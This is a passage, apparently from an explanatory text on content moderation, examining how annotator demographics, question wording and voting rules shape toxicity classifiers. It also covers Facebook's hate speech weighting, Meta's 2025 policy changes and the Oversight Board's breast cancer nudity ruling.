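Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, trained classifiers on different people's labels for the same comments. They used about 100,000 Wikipedia comments from the project that Perspective partly grew out of. For each comment rated by both men and women, they averaged ten ratings drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the men, the women or a balanced mix. They made ten training sets of each kind and trained a simple word-based classifier on each. They then tested the classifiers on new comments, separately against men's and women's labels. The table shows the share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught.

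| | Tested on men's labels | Tested on women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on men's labels | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Trained on women's labels | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Classifiers trained on women's labels performed almost the same as those trained on men's. Both did worse by women's standards than by men's, letting through more of the comments that women found toxic. Binns and colleagues describe this as more false positives for women, but the rates they report are for toxic comments that the classifiers missed. They found no such difference for acceptable comments.

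One likely reason is that women agreed with each other slightly less than men did (0.468 against 0.494, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), which makes women's judgments harder for a classifier to learn. Women also made up only 28.6% of the annotators, and men 55.6%, so the ten draws for a comment must often have repeated the same few women. Classifiers trained on a balanced mix caught more toxic comments by all three standards. Binns and colleagues chose gender mainly because it gave them large groups of equal size, and they warn against generalizing from the result about men and women.

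### What annotators know and what they believe

Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95. The second sentence means the same thing in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, and speakers of the dialect do not hear it as an insult. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for the source of such scores in two widely used collections of labelled tweets. In both, annotators had labelled tweets in the dialect as offensive or abusive more often than other tweets.

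Classifiers trained on these labels made the disparity worse. One of them wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that annotators had labeled inoffensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Because these errors are measured against the annotators' labels, they add to any bias in the labels. Overall accuracy again hid the problem, since it was higher for tweets in African American English (94.3% against 87.5%).

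Sap and colleagues tested the annotators' part in this by collecting new labels for 1,351 tweets. One group of annotators saw only the text, a second was also told the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Five people in each group rated every tweet. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the tweets in African American English.

| | Text only | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
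|---|---|---|---|
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |

The tweets were the same in all three columns, so the extra information must have changed the labels, although for the first question the effect of learning the dialect was too small to rule out chance. Some annotators may have recognised friendly language that they had misread before. Sap and colleagues accept that others may have been trying not to look prejudiced; three-quarters of the annotators were white. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much those labels would reduce the disparity in automatic decisions.

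The wording of the question mattered even more than the information about the author. Among annotators who saw only the text, asking whether a tweet could offend anyone, instead of whether it offended them, raised the share of "yes" answers by almost 16 percentage points. The person who writes such a question may influence the classifier more than the annotators who answer it.

In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and then answer questions about their politics and attitudes. Five posts were racist towards Black people, five were in African American English and five contained only swear words. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the racist posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). People who thought more strongly that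 hate speech does serious harm tended to rate them as more racist (0.53).

The annotators' own race made less difference than their scores on the racist beliefs scale. Black participants found the racist posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale. By a rough calculation from the published figures, race accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's average offensiveness ratings, and the racist beliefs scale accounts for about 26%. But that comparison overstates the importance of the beliefs scale, because the scale and the ratings partly measure nearly the same thing. The scale covers attitudes such as resentment of racial minorities, and in one of the test posts the writer asks why there is no white history month. Somebody who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist.

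Black and white annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. In a second study of 571 posts and 173 people, conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist, and people with traditional values also found them more offensive. Replacing white annotators with Black ones might therefore help speakers of the dialect less than telling annotators about the dialect would.

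These results also suggest that annotators differ in more than overall strictness. Conservative annotators were more lenient than liberal ones towards racist posts but stricter towards swearing. Because the two groups cannot be ranked on a single scale from lenient to strict, a majority vote among them can produce a standard that no annotator holds, as it did with Ana, Ben and Carla.

### Who gets protected: a simulation

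Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, asked what such differences mean for the people who read what is left after moderation. They reanalysed a large existing survey in which 16,221 American adults, recruited through Amazon's online piecework marketplace, judged 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. About five raters scored each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4 and then answered that it should be allowed, that it should be removed, or that it depended on the context. Chen and Lee counted only "should be removed", which made up 15% of the answers, as a vote for removal.

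On comments that divided opinion, women asked for removal slightly more often than men (33% versus 30%), and lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents slightly more often than others (33% versus 31%). Black, Asian and Hispanic respondents also asked for removal more often than white respondents. Yet women rated the comments as marginally less toxic than men did, which matches what Binns and colleagues found on Wikipedia. A filter trained on women's toxicity ratings would therefore be marginally more lenient than one trained on men's, but a filter trained on women's removal decisions would be stricter.

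Chen and Lee then simulated moderation. In each run they drew a pool of 20 respondents with a chosen make-up, say 90% men, while keeping the pool's other characteristics close to those of the general population. For each comment that someone in the pool had rated, they picked one of those raters at random and used that person's recorded answer to decide whether the comment stayed. They compared each group's average toxicity rating for all the comments with its average for those that stayed. If women's average fell from 1.0 to 0.8, moderation had reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 20%. They repeated this 2,000 times for each make-up.

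As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. In a pool that matched the US population, the reduction was slightly larger for women than for men (17.5% against 14.9%). In a pool that matched Reddit's moderators by gender, age and education, which made it about three-quarters male, the reduction was larger for men (15.0% against 12.1%).

Proportional representation did not help everyone equally. The pool that matched the US population was about 15% Black and 6% LGB, and these two groups still got the least protection. Across this pool and three others based on real populations, the reduction was 10.6% to 13.5% for Black users and 9.3% to 11.4% for LGB users, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. LGB users caught up only when LGB people made up about 40% of the pool. This is partly because a group with 6% of the seats decides about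 6% of the comments, and other people decide the rest by their own standards. Black and LGB respondents were also less likely than others to ask for the removal of comments that they themselves had rated extremely toxic, so even moderators from these groups would leave some of those comments up.

Chen and Lee simulated people's removal decisions but did not train a moderation classifier on them or observe a real platform. A classifier might reduce the differences between annotators or, as in the dialect study, enlarge them. The respondents were not professional moderators and had no platform rules to apply. The survey also deliberately included many comments that people disagree about, which probably makes the gaps larger than they would be in an ordinary feed.

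Another weakness of the design affects the smallest groups most. Only 12% of the comments had a rating from any Hispanic respondent, and almost none had two. So when a Hispanic member of the pool decided on a comment, the "Hispanic" toxicity rating used to measure the benefit usually came from that same person. People tend to remove what they personally find toxic, so this overlap can make individual taste look like protection for the group.

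Chen and Lee's second version allows a partial check. It used a model to estimate how respondents would have judged comments they had not rated, so that other people could decide on those comments. In the main simulation, moving from the population-matched pool to the other three cut the reduction for Hispanic users from 26.6% to about 15%. In the second version, the same changes lowered it by only 2.5 to 4 points. Women's disadvantage in the male-dominated pool was nearly as large as before, and Black and LGB users still came last. These results look more robust than the one for Hispanic users, but Chen and Lee adjusted the estimates to match patterns in the original ratings, so some of the overlap may remain.

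The second version also let them test voting rules. When a comment needed three votes out of five for removal, LGB users stayed behind others until LGB people made up about 70% of the pool, and Black users stayed behind white users until the pool was about 60% Black. In a pool with 10% LGB members, allowing any one of five reviewers to remove a comment widened the gap between LGB users and others from 5.9 points under a single reviewer to 13.8. This rule removes far more comments overall, and when nine in ten reviewers are not LGB, those reviewers presumably raise most of the extra objections.

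### Error or a different standard

A team that wants to keep minority judgments can change the training method instead of the pool of annotators. It can train on soft labels, which record how the annotators split, so that a vote of two to one becomes a label of 0.67. It can also model each annotator separately, as Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) proposed in *Dealing with Disagreements*.

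*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared both with ordinary majority labels. It used HateXplain, which contains 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on almost half of the posts. All three classifiers started from the same language model. The last two columns give their accuracy on posts where the annotators were unanimous and on posts where they were not.

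| Training method | Unanimous posts | Disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% |
| A separate output for each annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% |

All three methods lose 22 to 28 percentage points on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from how people collect labels and that no training method can fix it afterwards.

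The drop is less serious than it looks, because this kind of test counts only the majority's answer as correct. When annotators split two to one, one of the three is therefore marked wrong. The annotators themselves would score 100% on unanimous posts and about 67% on posts with a two-to-one split, so any classifier that resembles them will also show a gap.

The third method did not get a full trial either. Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the separate outputs before making a decision, which, as they acknowledge, merges the annotators' views again. An example shows why soft labels made so little difference. Suppose 20% of annotators object to a type of remark that everyone else accepts. Under majority voting, a random panel of three annotators would label such a remark as hateful about 10% of the time. With soft labels, its average label would be 0.2. A classifier that removes remarks scoring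 0.5 or higher would leave it up in both cases.

One advantage of the separate outputs was that the classifier was less confident in its mistakes on posts that annotators had divided between "hate speech" and "offensive". Its average confidence in these mistakes was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the majority-label classifier. A platform could send low-confidence posts to a human reviewer, and Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues likewise recommend using this kind of uncertainty to decide when a classifier should make no prediction.

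Whether this is worth doing depends on why the annotators disagreed. Outvoting one of the three is right if that person was careless, but if they had different standards, the majority label hides a real dispute. HateXplain offers some evidence because its annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that all three annotators had found objectionable but had divided between "hate speech" and "offensive". For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had. This overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

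So the annotators who disagreed had mostly noticed the same things, which is evidence against careless reading but doesn't rule it out. If a post contains one glaring slur, even an inattentive annotator will highlight it and may then pick either label without much thought. Three annotators per post are too few to distinguish a lasting difference in standards from a single slip, and the dataset has no information about who they were. The study also covers only one dataset and one language model.

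If "normal", "offensive" and "hate speech" are steps on one scale of severity, majority voting at least reproduces the standard of the middle annotator. But that may be a different person for each post, because the three annotators may change. Suppose 60% of all annotators would call a post hateful. The majority of a random panel of three will reach the opposite verdict about 35% of the time. Training a classifier on thousands of such verdicts averages out much of the luck, but individual test labels still depend partly on who was on the panel.

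Clearer rules reduce this kind of disagreement but do not end it. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.3 million decisions by moderators of 24 Reddit communities, most of which discuss politics or other controversial subjects. These moderators apply their own community's rules and usually know its habits. Even so, about one in seven decisions belonged to a disputed case, in which one moderator had removed a comment and another had approved it. In many of these cases a person was correcting a bot, so disagreement between people is less common than this figure suggests. But the logs show a dispute only if a second moderator stepped in, so they can miss disagreements that would appear in HateXplain, where three people judged every post.

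### Jury learning

Any set of annotators gives some groups more votes than others. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose that the operator of a classifier should openly choose how many votes each group gets. Using the survey that Chen and Lee later reanalysed, they first trained a model to predict how each of the survey's 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment, based on the text, the person's earlier ratings and the groups the person belongs to.

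The operator then describes a jury of, say, twelve seats, specifying how many go to women, how many to Black jurors and how many to conservatives. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and uses the result of the median jury.

Suppose a comment mocks transgender people, and the platform removes anything with an average rating of 1 or more on a scale from 0 to 4. The model predicts an average rating of 2.2 from LGBTQ+ jurors and 0.6 from everyone else. With one LGBTQ+ juror among the twelve, the jury's average is (2.2 + 11 × 0.6)/12 = 0.73, and the comment stays. With three, the average is exactly 1, and the platform removes it. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that automatically finds the smallest change in the jury that would change the verdict. For somebody who wants to contest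 a decision, knowing that three LGBTQ+ jurors instead of one would have changed it is more useful than knowing the score was 0.73.

Eighteen moderators of online communities were asked to design juries. They gave non-white people 2.9 times as much representation as the dataset did, and non-binary people 31.5 times as much. Their juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions, so the make-up of the jury matters in practice. This doesn't show that the new decisions were better, since there is no agreed standard to check them against. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same answer.

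A jury still decides by average or majority. If annotators like Ana, Ben and Carla each filled four of the twelve seats, a comment whose only offence was a threat would get four votes for removal and stay up as before. Jury learning changes who votes, so it can't by itself prevent verdicts that the majority reaches without a shared reason.

#### Who chooses the jury?

Gordon and colleagues leave the choice of jury to whoever builds the classifier, and they call the method progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". A company that wanted to remove less could try out juries until it found a lenient one, then describe the result as the community's judgment. In their example, the founder of a social network invites members to test different juries and agree on one. That would be fairer, but moderators designed the juries in their experiment, which did not test a public process like this.

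This objection applies at least as strongly to majority voting. A company that buys labels has also chosen a jury, usually without knowing who is on it. In Chen and Lee's sample of the survey, 72% of the respondents were white and fewer than 3% were Hispanic, because those were the people who took the job. An explicit jury can be just as skewed, but the company has to write down its make-up, which helps users only if the company also publishes it.

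#### Do demographics stand for views?

Annotators' demographics predict their judgments rather poorly. On divisive comments, women and men differed by three percentage points in how often they asked for removal, whereas any two annotators in the survey disagreed about 36% of the time on whether a comment was toxic. Sap and colleagues' work on attitudes also found that annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings of racist posts much better than their race did.

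Gordon and colleagues try to address this problem by modelling individuals, so that two Black women on a jury can vote differently, and by showing where each juror stands within their group. But the operator normally fills seats by group, and the repeated random draws push the outcome back towards the group's typical view. Counting a person's predicted vote on a comment they have never seen is also uncomfortable, especially when the prediction is off by more than half a point on average.

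Filling the seats by belief would be more accurate if a dataset recorded beliefs, but the operator would face the harder question of which beliefs to represent. Few people would want a hate speech jury to include those who score high on racist beliefs in proportion to their numbers. Leaving them out requires a view about which judgments are sound, and population counts can't provide one. Giving extra seats to the targets of abuse similarly rests on the claim that they understand the harm better or have more at stake, and the operator should have to defend that claim openly.

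#### Should a stated policy override opinions?

A platform that bans threats needs annotators to judge whether a post is a threat, regardless of how they feel about it. In List and Pettit's terms, the platform settles the grounds first and derives each verdict from them. It can then state a reason for every removal, and an annotator who ignores the rule has made an error.

Definitions alone have not removed annotators' influence, though. Sap and colleagues point out that annotators for many hate speech datasets received detailed definitions, yet some of those datasets still had labels biased against African American English. Reddit's moderators also have rules and still overrule one another. Someone also has to write the policy, and can do so without asking the people it affects. If the three annotators voted on the grounds, each ground would lose two to one, and the platform would remove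 nothing.

A policy works best where a rule concerns the content itself, such as a threat or a person's home address. It helps less where the label depends on how readers react, as in Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, because people differ in what makes them leave a discussion. Even with a carefully worded definition, a company has to decide which readers' reactions count, and a jury is a reasonable way to make that decision visible.

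## Facebook's hate speech system: weighing attacks on different groups

For years, Facebook applied its written hate speech policy in the same way to attacks on every group. In a report from its civil rights audit, Facebook (2019) defines hate speech as a direct attack on people based on a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, sex or sexual orientation. An attack can be violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority, an expression of contempt or disgust, or a call for exclusion or segregation. "Men are scum" and "Black people are scum" both break the policy.

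In 2017 the comedian Marcia Belsky wrote "Men are scum" under a post in which another comedian had shared hostile comments she had received, and Facebook banned Belsky for 30 days. According to *Men Are Scum* (van Zuylen-Wood, 2019), a magazine report from inside Facebook's policy meetings, moderators followed policy when they removed the comment. A revision finished in October 2017 sorted attacks into three tiers of severity, and the top tier included calls for violence and dehumanising words such as "scum". Engineers then trained the detection classifier to find only top-tier attacks. The tiers weighted attacks by kind, regardless of the target.

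### Why one rule gave unequal results

A rule with neutral wording can still protect groups unequally. Until 2017, Facebook's rules protected "white men" from attack but not "black children". Race and sex were protected characteristics but age was not, and a group lost protection if any characteristic defining it was unprotected. The 2017 revision fixed this, but enforcement remained uneven.

One reason is that some attacks, such as "Men are pigs", follow a simple formula and are much easier to detect. A 2021 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Press Herald, describes much harder examples of real hate speech that Facebook's researchers collected. One was a picture of a chimpanzee in a shirt, captioned as Michelle Obama, which is racist only if the image and the caption are read together. Another contained no slur or insult but proposed machine gun turrets as the only humanitarian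 aid needed at the border. Facebook had also decided not to let its software delete many slurs, which should have been easier to detect, because the software could not tell abuse from friendly use within a group. This protected people who reclaim slurs, but it also left up slurs that others meant as abuse.

The Post's sources add that the software concentrated on mild attacks because they were common. Suppose users post 9,000 simple attacks on white people and men in a day, and the classifier catches 80%, or 7,200. They also post 4,000 attacks on minorities, many using pictures, misspellings or sarcasm, and the classifier catches 20%, or 800. Attacks on white people and men are then 69% of attacks but 90% of removals, although race appears in neither the rule nor the threshold.

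People who describe discrimination tend to mention the group they believe is responsible. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) reports that Facebook's software often deleted such posts. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 members, had learned to write "wipipo" instead of "white". Members of a private group for Black women avoided "white", a capitalised "Black" and the phrase "men are trash". Users may be wrong about what triggers a filter, but Facebook's auditors also said the removal of posts condemning racism was one of the complaints they heard most often.

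### What Facebook's researchers found

In July 2019, an employee posted an internal chart comparing the hate speech Facebook's tools removed automatically with the hate speech users reported. NBC News obtained the chart, and Elinfonet's *Facebook ignored racial bias research, employees say* reprints the story. Attacks on white people were more common among the automatic removals than among the user reports, while attacks on Black, Jewish and transgender people were less common. The employee concluded that the tools "disproportionately defend white men".

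The comparison may exaggerate the problem, since users can't report a post that the software has already deleted. But if the software had caught the same share of attacks on every group, the deletions wouldn't have changed the mix of remaining posts. So this effect alone can't produce the gap, though differences in how readily people report attacks might.

A second chart, from June 2020, covered the height of the protests over the killing of George Floyd. The three derogatory terms the software removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker". It removed slurs against Black, Jewish and transgender people less often.

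Roughly 90% of the hate speech "subject to content takedowns" consisted of contempt, inferiority and disgust directed at white people and men, according to an internal document from April 2020 cited in the Press Herald reprint. This is a share of removals, so it doesn't show how much of the hate speech on Facebook had these targets or how many attacks on other groups the tools missed. It isn't an error rate either, because these removals were correct under the race-blind rule. The Post mentions the figure while discussing the detection software but doesn't say that it covers only automatic removals. The Post also notes that the time frame is unclear.

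A rough calculation suggests that the 90% covers only some removals. When Facebook later stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans, deletions fell by about 10,000 a day. If those had been 90% of all hate speech removals, the total would have been about 11,000 a day, or a million a quarter. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* gives a total of 7.4 million for Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2024. Removals may have grown a lot in four years, or the 90% may describe only one country, one tool or a sample.

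### The "worst of the worst" project

In 2019, Facebook's researchers surveyed more than 10,000 users online, showing them 75 examples of hate speech to learn which attacks they considered most harmful. Of the ten that users rated worst, five targeted Black people and two targeted LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The team expected resistance from management, so it also visited white conservatives in Southern states, who had similar views on the most objectionable content.

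The ranking depends on the 75 posts the researchers picked, and a survey like this provides little information about a group that most respondents have never heard of. User reports offered some independent support for the ranking. In 2019, 55% of the content users reported as most harmful targeted Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

Facebook scored types of attack by their perceived harm, so that "Gay people are disgusting" would have a higher priority for automatic removal than "Men are pigs". The actual scores are not public. In the invented queue below, the classifier estimates the probability that each post breaks the rule, and the system multiplies that probability by a severity weight.

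| Post | Probability | Severity weight | Product | Place with equal weights | Place with severity weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Men are pigs" | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 3 |
| "Gay people are disgusting" | 0.90 | 5 | 4.50 | 2 | 1 |
| "White people are stupid" | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 | 3 | 4 |
| A picture likening a Black politician to an ape | 0.40 | 8 | 3.20 | 4 | 2 |

If the company has time to deal with only two posts, it will choose "Men are pigs" and "Gay people are disgusting" under equal weights, and "Gay people are disgusting" and the picture under severity weights. The posts, the rule and the classifier's estimates are the same in both cases.

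The picture also illustrates a risk of using severity weights. The classifier rates it as more likely to be acceptable than not, perhaps because people often share such pictures to condemn them. Sending it to a human reviewer does little harm, but a system that deleted such pictures automatically would often silence people who were objecting to racism. Heavier weights for attacks on Black people can therefore lead to more wrongful removals of posts by Black people, unless the classifier gets better at distinguishing attacks from complaints about them.

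#### What executives rejected

In December 2019, the researchers were ready to propose that the software automatically remove hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQIA people and people of mixed race. They hoped to add other vulnerable groups after retraining the software. It would still automatically remove direct threats against anyone, and users could report everything else to human moderators.

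Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, and other executives reviewed the plan in February 2020 and rejected its main part. Three people told the Post that the executives thought it protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism. For example, the software would no longer have deleted contemptuous comments about Mexicans or women. The survey gives this objection some support, since users had ranked one comment about each of these groups among the ten worst. However, the plan would still have covered those two comments if they were direct threats.

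A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might resist the change because they regarded hate aimed at trans people as opinion. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone gave a different reason, saying the full plan would have meant fewer automatic removals of content such as statements of contempt for multiracial people. His example is puzzling because the Post lists multiracial people among the five groups the plan protected.

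The executives did approve a smaller change, which engineers announced internally in October 2020. The software began to treat contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans as "low-sensitivity" and stopped deleting them automatically. This led to about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. The comments still broke the written rule, and users could still report them. In the threshold formula, never deleting a post automatically, however certain the classifier is, means setting the cost of a missed violation to zero, at least until somebody reports it.

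### Equal rules or equal protection

Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's content policy, favoured one rule for everyone. In a 2018 meeting that van Zuylen-Wood attended, her staff discussed two ways to allow "Men are scum". Facebook could punish attacks based on gender less harshly than attacks based on race, but then "Women are scum" would stay up too. Or it could protect women from all hate speech and men only from calls for violence. The staff had research showing that attacks on women upset users more. Bickert pointed out that there are more than two genders, and that a policy built on this logic would end up protecting everybody except men.

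A single rule is easier for users to learn, and it means the company doesn't have to rank groups. Facebook told NBC News that it was very hard to work out who is privileged and who is marginalised around the world. A group that dominates one country may be a persecuted minority in another, so one worldwide list of vulnerable groups would be wrong in some places.

Supporters of weighting by harm reply that the same words can do more damage to some groups than to others. Facebook's own research found that American users on both sides of politics were more upset by attacks on traditionally marginalised groups than by similarly worded attacks on men or white people. One employee told NBC News that a company that treats everyone the same is "already making choices on the wrong side of history".

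Neither set of weights is neutral. If the company uses equal weights, it considers it as bad to miss "Men are pigs" as to miss "Gay people are disgusting", and its users disagree. Basing the weights on harm requires the company to rank the groups and choose whose opinion of harm to use. If it asks users, the weights will partly reflect their attitudes, as the annotator experiments in the previous section suggest.

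Much of the internal evidence counts against how Facebook enforced its rule, not against the rule itself. In the example with 13,000 attacks, the classifier catches 80% of attacks on white people and men but only 20% of those on minorities. Someone who believes in equal treatment should object to that too. Facebook could have kept one rule and checked whether its tools caught the same share of violations against each group. But it told Laura Murphy, who led the civil rights audit, that it did not record which groups hate speech targeted, and it did not share its researchers' findings with her team.

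Researchers who studied which users were being punished also met resistance. In mid-2019 they examined proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. Under these rules, users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than users who seemed to be white. The researchers had to infer race from advertising categories because the company did not let them ask users about it. Managers told them to stop, and Facebook later said the method was flawed. The advertising categories are a poor substitute for asking people, but the company's restrictions made a better study difficult.

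### What reviewers could not see

Facebook also hid context from its human moderators to protect users' privacy. Dwoskin and colleagues report that moderators judging hate speech could not see the comments around a post, the accompanying photos or the author's profile picture. This protection is valuable when about 15,000 moderators handle strangers' posts, but it left them, like Perspective, unable to tell some insults from jokes between friends.

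Reviewers also lacked some context for reasons unrelated to privacy. Facebook investigated wrongly removed posts and found that its review tool sometimes did not show captions right next to their photos, so a reviewer could see a racist image and overlook the caption condemning it. Facebook promised to make such context more prominent and to add a prompt asking whether the user was condemning the hate speech. It also tested having reviewers answer questions about a post before deciding, since the existing tool asked for the decision first.

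Facebook did not let reviewers override the wording of the policy in borderline cases, because it wanted to keep decisions consistent and limit personal bias. Reviewers therefore had little room to use the context they did see. In mid-2019, Facebook began letting software delete some hate speech without any human review.

### The Arabic terrorism classifier

The reported errors are far worse in Arabic. York and McSherry (2026) write in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. An earlier article by their organisation, the digital rights group EFF, traces the figure to a 2020 internal document about moderation in the Middle East and North Africa. An Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), instead attributes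 the errors to human moderators, reporting that they flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. Perhaps both people and software made the mistakes.

The meaning of the 77% figure is also uncertain. It probably means that 77% of the flagged posts were harmless, a precision of 23%, because if Facebook had flagged 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, most ordinary conversation in Arabic would have disappeared. At 23% precision, deleting every flagged post removes about 3.3 harmless posts for each one that breaks the rules. That makes sense only if missing a terrorist post is more than 3.3 times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one. Some people would accept that ratio for terrorism, but Arabic speakers bear nearly all of the harm from wrongful removals.

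Probably no one chose this ratio deliberately. According to MPR News, most of the moderators were Moroccan and struggled with Arabic's thirty or so dialects, and some moderators relied on Google Translate. Facebook admitted errors in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed, according to Israel Hayom's *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021). People mostly appeal when they think a decision is wrong, so the error rate among all takedowns may have been lower. These were mistakes under Facebook's own policy, but deciding how much to spend on Arabic speakers and better software was still a value choice.

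### The January 2025 changes

In January 2025, Meta decided to require more confidence before removing content and to search automatically only for illegal and high-severity violations. This changed the threshold and the severity weights for everyone at once. *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) includes a transcript in which Zuckerberg concedes that Meta will "catch less bad stuff". The company also dropped some rules about immigration and gender. Kaplan, by then its head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on Facebook whatever they can say on television or in Congress.

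Before the change, Meta had estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company halved its mistakes in the United States, partly by raising thresholds and switching off some error-prone systems. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

Social Media Today points out that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes. According to EMARKETER, removals of hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later. If 15% of these removals were mistakes before the change and 10% afterwards, roughly in line with Meta's estimates for all removals, then wrongful removals would have fallen from 1.11 million to 0.34 million, and correct ones from 6.29 million to 3.06 million. About four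 violating posts would have stayed up for every harmless post spared, so the change would be worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is at least four times as bad as a missed violation. The real ratio may be lower, because some of those posts did not break the new, looser rules.

Meta also publishes prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to violating posts. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content increased much more. The table's later figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

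| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | similar, apart from a brief rise due to a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

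Prevalence roughly tripled, but the January 2025 decision accounts for only part of the increase. Meta attributed some of the rise in the first quarter of 2025, and the rise in the second, to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It attributed the third-quarter rise largely to new reviewer training, which changed how people labelled the samples, and the rise in 2026 to world events. Mistakes also remain common in absolute terms. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or well over half a million a day.

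For less severe violations, Meta now relies more on users' reports. This could bring removals closer to what users find harmful, since the 2019 chart showed that users reported attacks on minorities that the tools missed. But someone has to see an attack before reporting it, and that person is often the target. People can also report posts just because they dislike them. The founder of the private group for Black women told the Post in 2020 that other users were constantly reporting its members.

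Meta's measures of precision and prevalence both depend on its own rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that its reviewers estimate precision by relabelling a sample of removed posts according to company policy, and a third person settles disagreements. When Meta permits something it used to ban, such posts no longer count towards prevalence. The digital rights group SMEX argues that the reported figures therefore probably understate the amount of harmful content.

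The headline precision figures are also global averages, which can hide serious failures in one language. Suppose one in every hundred removals is made by a classifier that is wrong 77% of the time, and the rest are made by classifiers that are right 92% of the time. The average precision is still 91.3%.

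## Nudity classifiers and the breast cancer post

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture for Pink October, an annual breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture had a title in Portuguese about signs of the disease and eight photographs of symptoms, with captions such as "ripples", "clusters" and "wounds". Five photographs showed uncovered female nipples. In the other three, the nipples were out of shot or behind a hand. The user added no other text. A nudity classifier for photos detected the post and removed it without human involvement.

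Facebook, which owned Instagram, had a written rule that allowed the post. The rule generally banned uncovered female nipples but permitted them in health-related situations, such as "breast cancer awareness". The user appealed, but Facebook was short of reviewers during the pandemic, and it's unclear whether a person looked at the appeal. The user then went to the Oversight Board, an outside panel that the company pays to review its moderation. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding.

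After the Oversight Board chose the case, Facebook restored the post in early December, called the removal a mistake and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board replied in its January 2021 ruling, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, that the user had lost the whole campaign month, and it still overturned the removal.

### An exception needs an input

Facebook's rule required users to make the purpose of nudity clear. This user did so only in the words on the picture, so a classifier that detects nipples but doesn't read those words can't apply the exception.

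Suppose users post 1,000 pictures with uncovered female nipples, and 20 of them are health posts. If the classifier can't distinguish the two kinds, it gives every picture a 98% probability of breaking the rule. A platform that removes everything above 90% deletes all 20 health posts. The classifier is right 98% of the time, but the platform in effect enforces a total ban, even though its written rule has an exception for health posts. The Board made a similar point about fully automated removal, in which "the content policies are essentially embedded into code".

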